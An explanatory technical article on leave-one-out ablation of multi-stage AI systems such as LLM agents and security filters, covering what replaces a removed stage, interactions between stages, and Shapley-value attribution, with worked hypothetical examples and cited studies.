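# Leave-one-out ablation of multi-stage AI decision policies

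## What removing one stage measures

Leave-one-out ablation estimates how much each part of an AI system contributes to its performance. The experimenter switches off one part, reruns the system on the same tasks, and takes the drop in performance as that part's contribution. Researchers who build agents on large language models (LLMs), or defenses against attacks on those agents, often use it to justify their designs.

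A multi-stage decision policy is a procedure that takes in a situation and produces a decision after several steps. For example, an agent that answers research questions may retrieve documents, make a plan, call tools to carry it out, and then check its answer. A security gateway, which screens what reaches an agent, may filter incoming text with simple rules, pass the rest to a classifier, and escalate doubtful cases to a person. A stage is any part of the policy that someone can switch off or replace while the rest still runs.

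The experimenter decides where one stage ends and another begins. In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agent harnesses, the tools, instructions and control code that turn a language model into an agent. They divided each harness by hand along boundaries in its code, such as those around a registered tool or a block of instructions under its own heading. They kept tightly coupled elements together, so a tool and the instructions for using it formed one module. This division gave 27 modules for OpenHands, a general-purpose agent. A finer division would have produced odd systems to test, such as an agent with instructions for a tool it no longer has.

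### The procedure

Let N be the set of all stages and S any subset of it, and let v(S) be the expected score of the policy when only the stages in S are active. The full system has expected score v(N), and the bare system, with every stage off, has expected score v(∅). An LLM can give different answers to the same input, so v(S) is a long-run average that any experiment only estimates.

The procedure has four steps.

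1. Fix the tasks, the metric and the settings, including the underlying model and the budget of steps or tokens.
2. Run the full system to estimate v(N).
3. For each stage i, switch off that stage alone and run the policy on the same tasks. This estimates v(N∖{i}), the score without stage i.
4. Subtract. The leave-one-out effect of stage i is v(N) − v(N∖{i}).

Leave-one-out ablation of a policy with n stages needs n + 1 configurations, which are the full policy and one version for each removed stage. A stage's effect is the full policy's score minus the score without that stage, so a positive effect means the stage helps and a negative one means removing it helps. For a metric where lower is better, such as the share of attacks that succeed, the subtraction is reversed.

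The choice of metric can determine whether removing a stage appears to have any effect. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces published computational models of cells and then runs ablations on them. When its developers removed the mechanism that gives each experiment its own isolated copy of the code, the task success rate did not change, but execution time rose from 45.2 to 78.5 minutes.

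Holding the settings fixed is hard because two runs of the same agent can differ by chance. One remedy is to replay recorded inputs. *ExploreAI* (2026), which studied an agent that tests virtual-reality and 3D applications, replayed the same logs of perception and navigation with one LLM decision disabled at a time, which kept run-to-run variation out of the comparison. But in a live run, an agent without its planner would go elsewhere and see other things, and a replay can reproduce that only as far as the logs allow.

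Some researchers also use a different baseline. Gao and colleagues compared each single-module ablation, task by task, with the median of all the single-module ablations rather than with the full harness. A module scores zero by this method if removing it hurts as much as a typical removal does, so the scores show which modules matter more than the typical one. Every module would score zero whether all of them were useless or all were equally useful.

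An ablation needs to define "off", since something always happens in place of the removed stage. *PublicAgent* (2025), which describes a pipeline of specialized agents for analyzing public data, removed one agent at a time and had the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the others, do that agent's work. This measured the value of a specialist over a generalist doing the same job.

### What the number means

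The leave-one-out effect measures how much a stage adds when all the other stages are present. *DAGLoop* (2026), on automated AI research, gives the general form. In the notation used here, the marginal effect of stage i given a set C of other stages is v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C), and a stage has one such effect for every C that can run. Leave-one-out ablation measures the case where C contains every other stage.

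The effect of removing a stage can depend heavily on which other stages remain. *NetAgent* (2026) reports ablations of an agent that detects attacks in network traffic, scored by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that are caught. Removing the agent's knowledge base of attacks lowered F1 by 5.39 points when the agent still had classifier tools, and by 68.94 points in the unsupervised setting, where it had none. Someone who saw only the first figure might well delete the knowledge base to save tokens, without knowing how much the agent relies on it when the classifiers are gone.

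Some combinations of stages cannot work. For example, a stage that checks the answer against retrieved documents needs a retrieval stage. *DAGLoop* therefore defines marginal effects only for sets of stages that satisfy the declared dependencies. Removing retrieval alone from a policy with such a checking stage also disables checking, so the effect attributed to retrieval includes the loss of both stages.

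Removing a stage also measures how much the finished system depends on it, not how much worse the system would be if the same people had built it without that stage. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) measured both on neural networks that label sequences, first by cutting blocks out of a trained network and then by training a new network without them. On real haplotypes (sets of genetic variants inherited together), cutting the blocks lowered accuracy by 0.2919, while retraining without them lowered it by 0.0181, about a sixteenth as much. The network trained without the blocks got most of the context they had supplied from its normalization layers. There is no reason to expect the same ratio in an agent made of prompts and tools, but the distinction still applies. Prompts written around a retrieval stage may work poorly once that stage is removed, and a week of rewriting them might recover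 much of the loss.

### A worked example

A hypothetical agent has three stages: retrieval, planning and checking. Its developers run it on a fixed set of tasks once with all three stages, once with each stage removed on its own, and once with all three removed.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Points lost against the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 62% | – |
| Without retrieval | 40% | 22 |
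| Without planning | 55% | 7 |
| Without checking | 60% | 2 |
| None of the three | 25% | 37 |

Retrieval appears to be the most important stage and checking nearly dispensable, which is a fair reading if it refers only to removing one stage from this particular agent. The three effects do not add up to the stages' combined effect. They sum to 22 + 7 + 2 = 31 points, but the three stages together raise the agent from 25% to 62%, a gain of 37 points. The remaining six points cannot be assigned to any single stage.

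If each stage contributed the same amount regardless of which others were present, the two totals would agree. The gap between them is the first sign of interaction, meaning that the effect of at least one stage depends on the other stages present. Leave-one-out ablation does not require the configuration in the last row, but it is worth running because it takes little extra compute and the gap would not be visible without it.

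The gap does not show which stages interact, because the table covers only five of the eight on/off combinations of the three stages. It omits the three in which only one stage is on.

### Adding instead of removing

Those missing runs would give the add-one effect of each stage i, v({i}) − v(∅), which is the gain from adding that stage alone to the bare system. This effect suits a developer who is starting from nothing and can add only one stage, whereas the leave-one-out effect suits one deciding what to cut from a working system. A stage has a single "contribution" only if the stages do not interact, although people often treat the two effects as rival estimates of such a quantity.

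*Orak* (2025), a benchmark in which LLM agents play video games, tested GPT-4o with a planning module, a reflection module, both, or neither, and reported each version's average rank across the games, where lower is better. The rank was 3.4 with neither module, 3.3 with planning alone, and 3.1 with reflection alone, so the add-one effects are 0.1 and 0.3. With both modules it was 2.2, so removing planning from the complete agent worsens the rank by 0.9 and removing reflection worsens it by 1.1. Planning's leave-one-out effect is therefore nine times its add-one effect, though the exact ratios deserve little weight because ranks depend on which other agents are in the table. The leave-one-out effects sum to 2.0, more than the joint gain of 1.2, whereas those of the invented agent summed to less than its joint gain. With the much smaller model Llama-3.2-3B, the agent ranked 5.6 with reflection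 alone and 6.1 with both modules, which gives planning a negative leave-one-out effect.

The meaning of an add-one effect also depends on what the bare system retains. When Gao and colleagues disabled every module of PaperQA2, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers, only a direct call to the model remained, with no tools. The customer-service harness in the same study kept its domain tools and policy document even when bare, so a stage added to it starts from much more than a stage added to the bare PaperQA2.

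Leave-one-out effects describe only small changes to the full system. OpenHands solved 29.44% of the tasks that Gao and colleagues drew from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. With 24 of its 27 modules removed, it solved 35.00%, and with all 27 removed, 14.44%. The 35.00% figure is the best of several configurations, so it is probably somewhat inflated. Still, the single-module ablations gave the researchers only an order in which to remove modules, and they had to run the three-module harness to learn how well it performed.

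### Adding in a fixed order

Many papers report neither of these effects and print a ladder instead: the baseline, the baseline plus A, the baseline plus A and B, and so on up to the full system. This is cumulative ablation, and each stage gets credit for the step at which it enters. Its attraction is that the credits always add up. For stages 1 to n the sum is

[v({1}) − v(∅)] + [v({1,2}) − v({1})] + … + [v(N) − v(N∖{n})],

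in which every intermediate term cancels and v(N) − v(∅) remains. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), which treats the same problem for investment strategies, sets out this property and then the defect that comes with it: the credit depends on the order in which the features enter.

On any ladder that adds checking last, the invented agent goes from 60% to 62% at the final step, so checking gets 2 points, and retrieval and planning divide the other 35. On a ladder that adds retrieval last, retrieval gets 22 points, and planning and checking divide the other 15. The last stage added always gets its leave-one-out effect, and the first gets its add-one effect. The three leave-one-out effects are therefore the final steps of three different ladders, so they need not add up to the total gain.

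*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv et al., 2026) includes a typical ladder, written for a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do the work of a research intern. The baseline scores 61.2, adding A gives 66.2, adding B gives 67.2, and adding C gives 67.7. The draft's intended takeaway is that A provides the largest gain, which may be true, but A was also added first. If A and B do overlapping work, adding B first might have given B most of the five points credited to A.

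A second invented table from the same benchmark should cover all eight combinations of three components, but the rows for B alone and for B with C are missing. The full system scores 0.981, and the leave-one-out effects of B and C are 0.125 and 0.079. The leave-one-out effect of A can't be calculated because it requires the missing score for B with C. The paper's claim that A is the most critical component is therefore based only on comparisons between systems without B.

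### Where the method comes from

Clinical psychologists run the same experiment on therapies and call it a dismantling study. *Protocol for a randomized controlled dismantling study of an internet-based intervention* sets out a leave-one-out design for depressive symptoms: one group receives the whole program, a second the program without its positive-psychology component, and a third the program without behavioral activation, which gets patients doing things again. Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, warn against reading too much into such trials. They cite a well-known study by Jacobson and colleagues that compared full cognitive behavioral therapy with two reduced versions, with 50 patients in each group, and found no significant difference. All three groups received behavioral activation, the only element in the smallest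 version, so the trial could not measure its effect and tested the other elements only in its presence. Some observers nevertheless concluded that behavioral activation was sufficient for the therapy's effect. Watkins and Newbold use the term "simple effect" for the effect of one component with the others held at one particular setting, and a leave-one-out effect is a simple effect.

The word "ablation" comes from surgery, where it means the removal of tissue. Its use in AI is an analogy to researchers damaging part of a brain to learn what that part did. Sheikholeslami and Meister (2021) draw this comparison for deep learning, noting that there is no good theory of how the parts of a network or a brain produce the whole, so experimenters alter the parts and watch what happens. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the term into the field in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems,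 published in 1975. Engineers had designed every component of those systems but could not say how much each contributed to the result. Soon afterward, in *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, Paxton (1976) ran every combination of four design choices on 60 simulated utterances each and analyzed the interactions as well as the separate effects.

Newell's method requires the system to degrade gracefully, meaning that it still works to some extent with a part missing. If the parser crashes without the word recognizer, removing either one reduces the score to zero, and the experimenter learns only that the system needs both. Experimenters usually avoid this by replacing the component with a cruder one, such as an exhaustive search in place of a selective one. The change in score then measures the original component's contribution relative to its replacement.

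## What takes the place of a removed stage

The score without a stage depends partly on what replaces it. "We removed the planner" may mean that the tool-calling stage received the bare task, an empty plan, a plan for some other task, or a plan from a cheaper model. These are separate experiments, but the notation v(N∖{i}) doesn't distinguish them. If v_r(N∖{i}) is the score when r replaces stage i, the leave-one-out effect is v(N) − v_r(N∖{i}), which can vary with r.

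The invented three-stage agent solved 62% of its tasks with all its stages and 40% without retrieval. Suppose its developers got the 40% by deleting retrieval, so the planning stage saw only the question, and then tried four replacements for retrieval.

| What the planning stage receives | Tasks solved | Change from the full system |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 40% | −22 |
| The question and a fixed note that no documents are available | 45% | −17 |
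| The question and another question's documents | 31% | −31 |
| The question and the results of a plain keyword search | 57% | −5 |
| The question and documents that an expert chose | 74% | +12 |

The developers could report that retrieval is worth 5, 17, 22 or 31 points, and each figure would be a correct result of removing it. By contrast, substituting the expert's documents measures how much the agent would gain if retrieval made no mistakes.

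### Removing, fixing, scrambling and simplifying

Deletion with pass-through means switching the stage off and passing its input directly to the next stage. This works for filters, rewriters and checkers, whose output is the same kind of thing as their input. Without a checker, for example, the draft answer goes out as it is. Deletion shows what would happen if the stage were switched off in the deployed system. But a router that turns a customer's request into the name of a department can't be bypassed, because the next stage needs a department name, so the experimenter has to supply one.

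Constant substitution replaces a router's answer with the same one every time, such as "general inquiries". The loss in performance then measures how much the agent benefits from the router's ability to tell requests apart, though it also depends on which constant the experimenter picks. Researchers who ablate parts of neural networks usually pick zero or the part's average output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Replacing the output with zero removes both, while replacing it with the average removes only the variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. A router has no average output, so the closest equivalent is its most common answer. In a security gateway, fixing a classifier's answer at "safe" may differ from deleting the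 classifier, since deletion can leave the text for another layer to check.

A random or resampled output is one that the stage produced for some other input. It has the right format and occurs at a realistic frequency, but it doesn't fit the current input. In the table, the agent does nine points worse with the wrong documents than with none. Those nine points measure the harm of misleading documents and shouldn't count toward retrieval's contribution.

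A more careful version replaces the stage's output with the output it gives on a paired input that differs only in the respect under study. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a behavior, uses this counterfactual replacement because it sets a component only to values it really produces. However, the choice of pairs partly defines the task. If the model has to name the recipient of a gift and the paired sentence contains a random name instead, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a narrower skill than producing the right name.

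Replacing a stage with a simpler substitute shows whether the stage's particular design is worth using. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this a component swap and distinguishes it from leave-one-out removal. One of its examples replaces a learned scheduler with a first-in, first-out queue. In *PublicAgent*, the orchestrator acted as a substitute when it took over the work of each missing specialist. A weaker language model in the same role is also a substitute. The result is less informative when the substitute is poor, because almost any stage looks valuable compared with a poor substitute.

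### Supplying a perfect output

Removal can't show which stage most needs improvement. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) describes a method that can, error analysis by parts, using a pipeline that recognizes Siamese cats. A detector crops the picture around the cat, and a classifier judges the breed from the crop. For each picture that the pipeline gets wrong, a person draws the correct box and runs the classifier on the new crop. If the classifier answers correctly, the person attributes the error to the detector, and otherwise to the classifier. If 90 out of 100 errors are attributed to the detector, the team should work on the detector.

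With three stages A, B and C in sequence, the tester first supplies a perfect output for A. If the final answer is still wrong, the tester also supplies a perfect output for B, and attributes any remaining error to C. This rule is biased toward blaming early stages. For example, when a cat detector crops a picture badly, the crop may still show enough of the cat for a skilled person to name the breed. Either a better detector or a better breed classifier would then have fixed the mistake, but the rule assigns it to the detector. Ng also notes that the order of A and B can change the results slightly when neither uses the other's output, as with the car detector and the pedestrian detector in a self-driving car.

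Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, give made-up figures for a face-recognition pipeline with 85% accuracy. Perfect background removal raises accuracy to 85.1%, and perfect face detection raises it to 91%. Perfectly locating the eyes, nose and mouth raises it to 95%, 96% and 97% respectively, and a perfect final classifier raises it to 100%. The figures appear to be cumulative, with each step keeping the earlier perfect outputs, so the gain credited to each stage depends on the order, as it does when researchers add stages one by one. The last step always reaches 100% because the perfect output of the final stage is the right answer.

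Ng distinguishes substituting perfect outputs, which explains the gap between current and perfect performance, from ablation, which explains the gap between a poor baseline and current performance. The two methods can rank the same stages in opposite orders. For example, if a retrieval stage almost always finds the right documents, removing it may hurt performance more than removing any other stage, while perfecting it may help the least.

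The method needs someone who can produce the perfect output, so it suits tasks that people do well. It is harder to apply to agents, because a task may have many good plans, and a person who knows the final answer can easily put part of it into the plan. The method can also attribute a design flaw to a single stage. In Ng's driving example, a path planner receives only the positions of cars and pedestrians. It drives badly even when those positions are perfect, so the method assigns the error to the planner. But a person with the same information would do no better, because the pipeline lacks a stage that detects lane markings.

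### Why deletion can overstate importance

Suppose a tool-calling stage has a prompt that begins "Carry out the plan below", and the experimenter deletes the planner. The prompt now refers to a plan that isn't there. The score drops partly because the stage has no plan and partly because its prompt no longer makes sense. Only the first effect reflects the planner's contribution.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of replacing the output of a neural network component. The replacement removes information about the current input, which Li and Janson call deletion (a narrower sense than switching a stage off). It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The false information may cause the rest of the network to treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with what the other components carry and produce a combination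 that never arose in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a consequence for pruning. Setting an irrelevant component to zero may disturb later components that matter, so researchers who prune this way have to keep more of the model to preserve its performance.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far a replacement pushes a component. They pair each true statement with a false one that is otherwise identical. If a component has the value a on the original statement and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a′ − a. A replacement value v then has the dose

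λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the component its value for the opposite statement. Suppose a component has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. Then m = 4 and Δ = −4, so setting the component to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes it beyond its value for the false statement. If the component's average over the whole dataset is 3, replacing it with that average gives a dose of −0.5. Neither method gives the neutral value of 4, and both doses would be different for another pair of statements.

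The dose matters because later components respond to it. Ahmad and colleagues found that, for doses between −1 and +1, the contribution of most later components they tested changed roughly linearly with the dose, with a slope reliably different from zero for 68 of 81. A single ablation gives only one point on each line. Some of these components counteract the ablated one even in the intact model, so weakening it also weakens their counteraction, and the model seems to repair itself. An agent's planner has no equivalent scale, but developers can still degrade a stage gradually, for instance by replacing two, five and then all ten of the retrieved documents, to see whether the loss grows steadily or comes all at once.

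### The constant that does least harm

Li and Janson's remedy is to choose the replacement that does the least damage. They want to know the best performance the model could have achieved without the component, with everything else unchanged. The replacement must carry no information about the current input, a condition that zero, the average and a random resample all meet. Optimal ablation uses the constant

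a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the full model's prediction on input X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss, or the distance between the two predictions. The argument that no other uninformative replacement can do better is short. A random replacement drawn independently of the input has an expected loss equal to the average of the losses of the constants it might take. An average can't be lower than its smallest member, and a* has the smallest loss. Any extra damage from zero, the average or a resample therefore comes from spoofing, since a* supplies no more information about the input than they do.

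Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, by ablating its attention heads and other processing blocks one at a time. In each test sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name.

| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
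|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation thus made the damage look about nine times as large as it had to be, and the average made it look three times as large. The last column compares each method's ranking of the components with the one from counterfactual replacement, which Li and Janson considered perhaps the best earlier measure where suitable pairs exist. Zero ablation did worst here too, so its errors aren't just in scale. These figures come from one small model and one task, and the loss measures departure from the full model's predictions rather than from the right answers.

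Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but may not eliminate it, because every possible constant could convey something misleading. It also measures how much a stage's information matters, so an operator who wants to know what happens when the retrieval service fails should instead test the error message that the service actually returns.

Developers of an LLM agent usually can't find a* by gradient descent, as Li and Janson did, but they can try several fixed texts in place of the missing plan: an empty string, a note that no plan is available, or a generic plan that fits most tasks. The text with the highest score gives the smallest leave-one-out effect of those tried, and the effect under the true optimum would be the same or smaller. They should choose the text on one set of tasks and measure the effect on another, because the highest score on the first set will be partly due to chance.

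Mueller and colleagues later compared optimal ablation with other ways of finding circuits, the small sets of connections that carry out a task inside a model. On the gift-giving task with GPT-2-small, circuits found with average replacement and optimal ablation had error scores of 0.29 and 0.30, against 0.03 for counterfactual replacement and 0.75 for random circuits. This is weaker evidence against optimal ablation than it looks. The benchmark scored every circuit by counterfactual replacement, which favors circuits found the same way. Its developers also fitted the constants separately from the circuit to save computation, whereas Li and Janson fit them together. Mueller and colleagues also report that optimal ablation becomes prohibitively slow as models grow.

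Other researchers have kept the simpler replacements and checked whether their results depend on which one they use. Broad patterns often stay the same. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same division of a model into specialized groups of neurons with zero, average and counterfactual replacement. Rankings of single components vary more. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a ranking by single removals identified backup components with an accuracy of 0.603 with zero replacement and 0.753 with average replacement, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

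Agreement between two ablation methods may also mean very little. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the losses from zero and average ablation and found correlations of at least 0.988 in five language models, but 0.541 in GPT-2. The five models had average activations close to zero, so the two methods made nearly the same replacement.

### Whether the other stages readjust

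The remaining stages can be left unchanged, as they have been so far, or adapted by rewriting prompts that mention the missing stage, adjusting thresholds or retraining weights. Statisticians face the same choice when they measure how much a variable contributes to a prediction.

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Regression*, refit. Their method, leave-one-covariate-out inference, fits a model on half of the data, fits it again on the same half without variable j, and compares the two on the other half. For a new case with outcome Y, the excess error is

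Δ_j = |Y − μ̂₋ⱼ(X)| − |Y − μ̂(X)|,

where μ̂ is the full model's prediction and μ̂₋ⱼ the prediction of the model that never had variable j. In one example, Lei and colleagues generated 200 observations of 500 variables, of which only five affected the outcome. The full model selected 17 variables, the five real ones and 12 irrelevant ones. They then left out each of the 17 in turn, and each time they also repeated the procedure that sets the model's tuning parameter. The intervals for the median excess error were well above zero for the five real variables and close to zero for the rest. An agent developer who follows this example would reset the thresholds of the remaining stages after each removal, instead of keeping values chosen for the full system.

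It takes less computation to keep the fitted model and shuffle one variable's values across cases. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that this can give misleading rankings of importance when variables are correlated. For example, shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records sex makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men, who are absent from its training data. In the paper's simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise, and two of the variables had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. They ranked the variables correctly when none were correlated, and linear models did so in both cases, so the error came from flexible models making predictions far from their training data.

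Refitting had the opposite effect. When Hooker and Mentch removed one of the correlated variables and trained a new model, the other supplied much of the same information, so each looked less important than its weight would suggest. Whether the model is refitted can change a practical conclusion. When they predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 variables, temperature looked important if they only shuffled its values, but quite unimportant if they also retrained the model on the shuffled data, probably because variables such as the time of year could stand in for it.

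Shuffling can avoid impossible combinations without refitting. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) predict each variable from the others and shuffle only the part that the others can't predict, after a transformation that keeps values within the observed range. They prove that the shuffled data follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes how the variables depend on each other. A rough equivalent for an agent would be to replace retrieved documents with those for a closely related question, so that later stages receive a plausible combination.

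### Matching the method to the question

An ablation that measures what a stage does in the deployed system keeps every other prompt, threshold and weight fixed, and gives the next stage exactly what it would receive if the removed stage were off. Any confusion this causes counts in the result, because it would also occur in the deployed system. To isolate the value of the stage's information, the ablation instead replaces the stage's output with the least harmful constant.

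Removing a stage and retuning the rest tests whether an equally good system could exist without that stage. With enough tuning, the retuned system should do at least as well as one with the stage removed and nothing else changed, since the tuner can always keep the existing settings. The refitted effect should therefore be smaller than the effect measured without retuning, apart from noise and overfitting. How much smaller depends on the amount of tuning, so a fair comparison gives the reduced system as much tuning as the full one had.

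### What to state about the replacement

A reader can interpret a leave-one-out effect only if the researchers state:

- what the next stage received, giving the exact text, value or rule, and where the removed stage's own input went;
- for a random replacement, which pool it came from and how many draws they made;
- for a constant or a simpler substitute, how they chose it, and whether they measured the effect on different tasks from those they used to choose it;
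- for a perfect output, who produced it and whether that person knew the final answer;
- which prompts, thresholds and weights they changed after the removal, and how much tuning each version received;
- whether the remaining stages got the steps or tokens that the removed stage used to spend;
- how many runs crashed or produced unreadable output, separately from runs that gave a wrong answer;
- whether the ranking of stages held under a second replacement that differs substantially from the first.

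## How interactions between stages distort the result

Once the developers choose what replaces each removed stage, every set of stages S has a definite expected score v(S). For the invented three-stage agent, the leave-one-out effects added up to six points less than the total gain of 37. Suppose its developers run each stage on its own to find out why. The agent solves 53% of its tasks with retrieval alone and 40% with planning alone. With checking alone it solves 25%, no better than the bare system.

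### Splitting the score into joint terms

With a score for every combination, the developers can split the full score into one term for each set of stages. Let m(T) be the part of the score that the stages in T produce jointly, beyond what smaller groups of them produce. Then

v(S) = Σ m(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

The sum includes the empty set, whose term m(∅) is the bare system's score. Game theorists call m(T) the Harsanyi dividend of T. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, calculate it recursively: start with the smallest sets, and for each larger set subtract from its score the terms of all the sets inside it. For one stage and for two stages, this gives

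m({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅),

m({i,j}) = v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

The general formula is m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) v(R), summed over all subsets R of T, where |T| is the number of stages in T. The invented agent has these terms:

| Set of stages | Term, in points |
|---|---|
| None (the bare system) | 25 |
| Retrieval | 28 |
| Planning | 15 |
| Checking | 0 |
| Retrieval and planning | −8 |
| Retrieval and checking | 2 |
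| Planning and checking | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

The gains from retrieval and planning overlap. Retrieval alone adds 28 points and planning alone adds 15, which would take the agent to 68% if the gains were additive, but with both stages it solves only 60%. Checking adds two points when retrieval is present and nothing otherwise, as expected, because it compares answers with retrieved documents.

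The add-one effect of stage i is m({i}) by definition. Removing stage i from the full system removes every term whose set contains i and leaves the others alone, so the leave-one-out effect is

v(N) − v(N∖{i}) = Σ m(T), summed over all T that contain i.

This gives 28 − 8 + 2 = 22 for retrieval, 15 − 8 = 7 for planning, and 0 + 2 = 2 for checking, which matches the ablation.

A term shared by two stages appears in both of their leave-one-out effects, and a term shared by three stages appears in three. The effects therefore sum to Σ |T| m(T), while the total gain is Σ m(T), with both sums taken over the non-empty sets. The difference is

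Σ (|T| − 1) m(T), summed over all T with at least two stages.

For the invented agent, the weighted sum of the joint terms is −8 + 2 = −6, which accounts for the six missing points. The leave-one-out effects add up to the total gain only if the joint terms are all zero or cancel each other out. If the overlap had subtracted five points and the dependence of checking on retrieval had added five, the totals would have agreed even though two pairs of stages interacted.

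*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports an ablation with a much larger gap, for a neural network that labels land use in images. The full network scores 0.5582 on a measure of how well the predicted areas match the true ones, and the baseline scores 0.4657, a difference of 0.0925. Removing the full network's four components one at a time lowers the score by 0.0133, 0.0073, 0.0060 and 0.0018, which adds up to only 0.0284. The researchers infer that the components overlap and can compensate for each other. That is probably part of the explanation, but they never trained a network with all four components disabled, so the baseline may differ from the full network in other ways too. They also ran each version only once.

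### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids the multiple counting. As *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) explains, it shares each joint term equally among the members of its set:

φ_i = Σ m(T)/|T|, summed over all T that contain i.

Retrieval gets 28 − 4 + 1 = 25 points, planning gets 15 − 4 = 11, and checking gets 1. These add up to 37.

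The more familiar formula defines the Shapley value as a stage's average credit over all the orders in which someone could build the system up, one stage at a time. With n stages,

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without stage i.

The first bracket is the fraction of the n! orders in which exactly the stages in S come before i. The two formulas agree because a joint term enters the score only when the last stage in its set is added, and that stage gets all the credit. Each stage in the set is last in the same number of orders, so averaging over all orders divides the credit equally among them. The credits in each order add up to the total gain, so their averages do too.

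Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that weighting the orders by any probability distribution also divides the whole gain, and that the Shapley value weights them all equally. Researchers who know that some orders make no sense can give those orders less weight. Equal weights can also produce odd results. In one of their examples, a model adds two independent inputs and does not use a third, which is correlated with the first. The Shapley value divides up the variance of the model's output that the inputs explain. The unused input receives a Shapley value of ρ²/4, where ρ is the correlation, or about 20% of the total when ρ is 0.9. Its leave-one-out effect is zero, which is the better answer if the question is whether the model uses that input.

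The choice of rule also matters less than the choice of v, because no rule for dividing a score can correct a score that measures the wrong thing. If the developers had replaced retrieval with irrelevant documents, the Shapley values would have divided up the harm from those documents along with the rest of the score.

### Overlap and dependence in their simplest forms

Three two-stage policies show how much interactions between stages can distort leave-one-out effects. The first has two independent filters that each catch 90% of attacks, so the second filter catches 90% of what the first misses. In the second policy, the filters are identical and catch the same attacks. The third is an agent with two steps that must both succeed. The steps are independent, and their success rates are 90% and 80%. A filter that is off lets everything through, and a step that is off always fails.

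| Policy | First stage alone | Second stage alone | Both | Joint term | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent filters | 90 | 90 | 99 | −81 | 9 | 49.5 |
| Identical filters | 90 | 90 | 90 | −90 | 0 | 45 |
| Two necessary steps | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 36 |

The independent filters each catch 90% of attacks, so both would catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them. Their joint term is minus 81 points because adding their separate scores counts those attacks twice. Together the filters block 99% of attacks, but leave-one-out ablation gives each only 9 points, or 18 in total. The 9 points still correctly measure the effect of switching off just one filter, which lets in another 9% of attacks.

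When two filters are identical, removing either one doesn't change the result, but removing both eliminates the whole defense. A developer who simultaneously deletes every stage with a leave-one-out effect of zero would therefore delete both filters. Removing one stage and then repeating the ablation avoids this, because the remaining filter now has an effect of 90 points.

Removing either of the two necessary steps lowers success by 72 points, from 72% to zero. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* treats the gap between the full system and the reduced one as the removed component's contribution, so by that measure each step contributes 100% of the result. The guide warns that an ablation can't establish that components are independent. Leave-one-out ablation also can't show which step is weaker. Supplying a perfect output for the first step would raise success from 72% to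 80%, and doing the same for the second would raise it to 90%, so the second step has more room for improvement.

The filters are redundant, and the necessary steps depend on each other. If a stage never becomes more useful as other stages are added, its leave-one-out effect is the smallest of its marginal effects and its add-one effect is the largest. If it never becomes less useful, the order is reversed. The Shapley value lies between the two in both cases, and with two stages it is their average. These bounds may not hold in a system with both redundant and dependent stages. The GPT-4o agent that played video games in *Orak* resembled the necessary steps, since the joint term for planning and reflection was 0.8 out of a total gain of 1.2 ranks.

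### Removing two stages together

Finding which stages interact near the full system takes one more run per pair. For stages i and j, the pairwise interaction is

I_ij = v(N) − v(N∖{i}) − v(N∖{j}) + v(N∖{i,j}).

The interaction between stages i and j can be measured as the leave-one-out effect of i minus the effect i would have if j were already removed. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) defines the same difference for any set of other stages left on. The difference equals the joint term m({i,j}) when no other stages are on, and the sum of m(T) over every set T containing both i and j when all of them are. These two values can differ when three or more stages interact.

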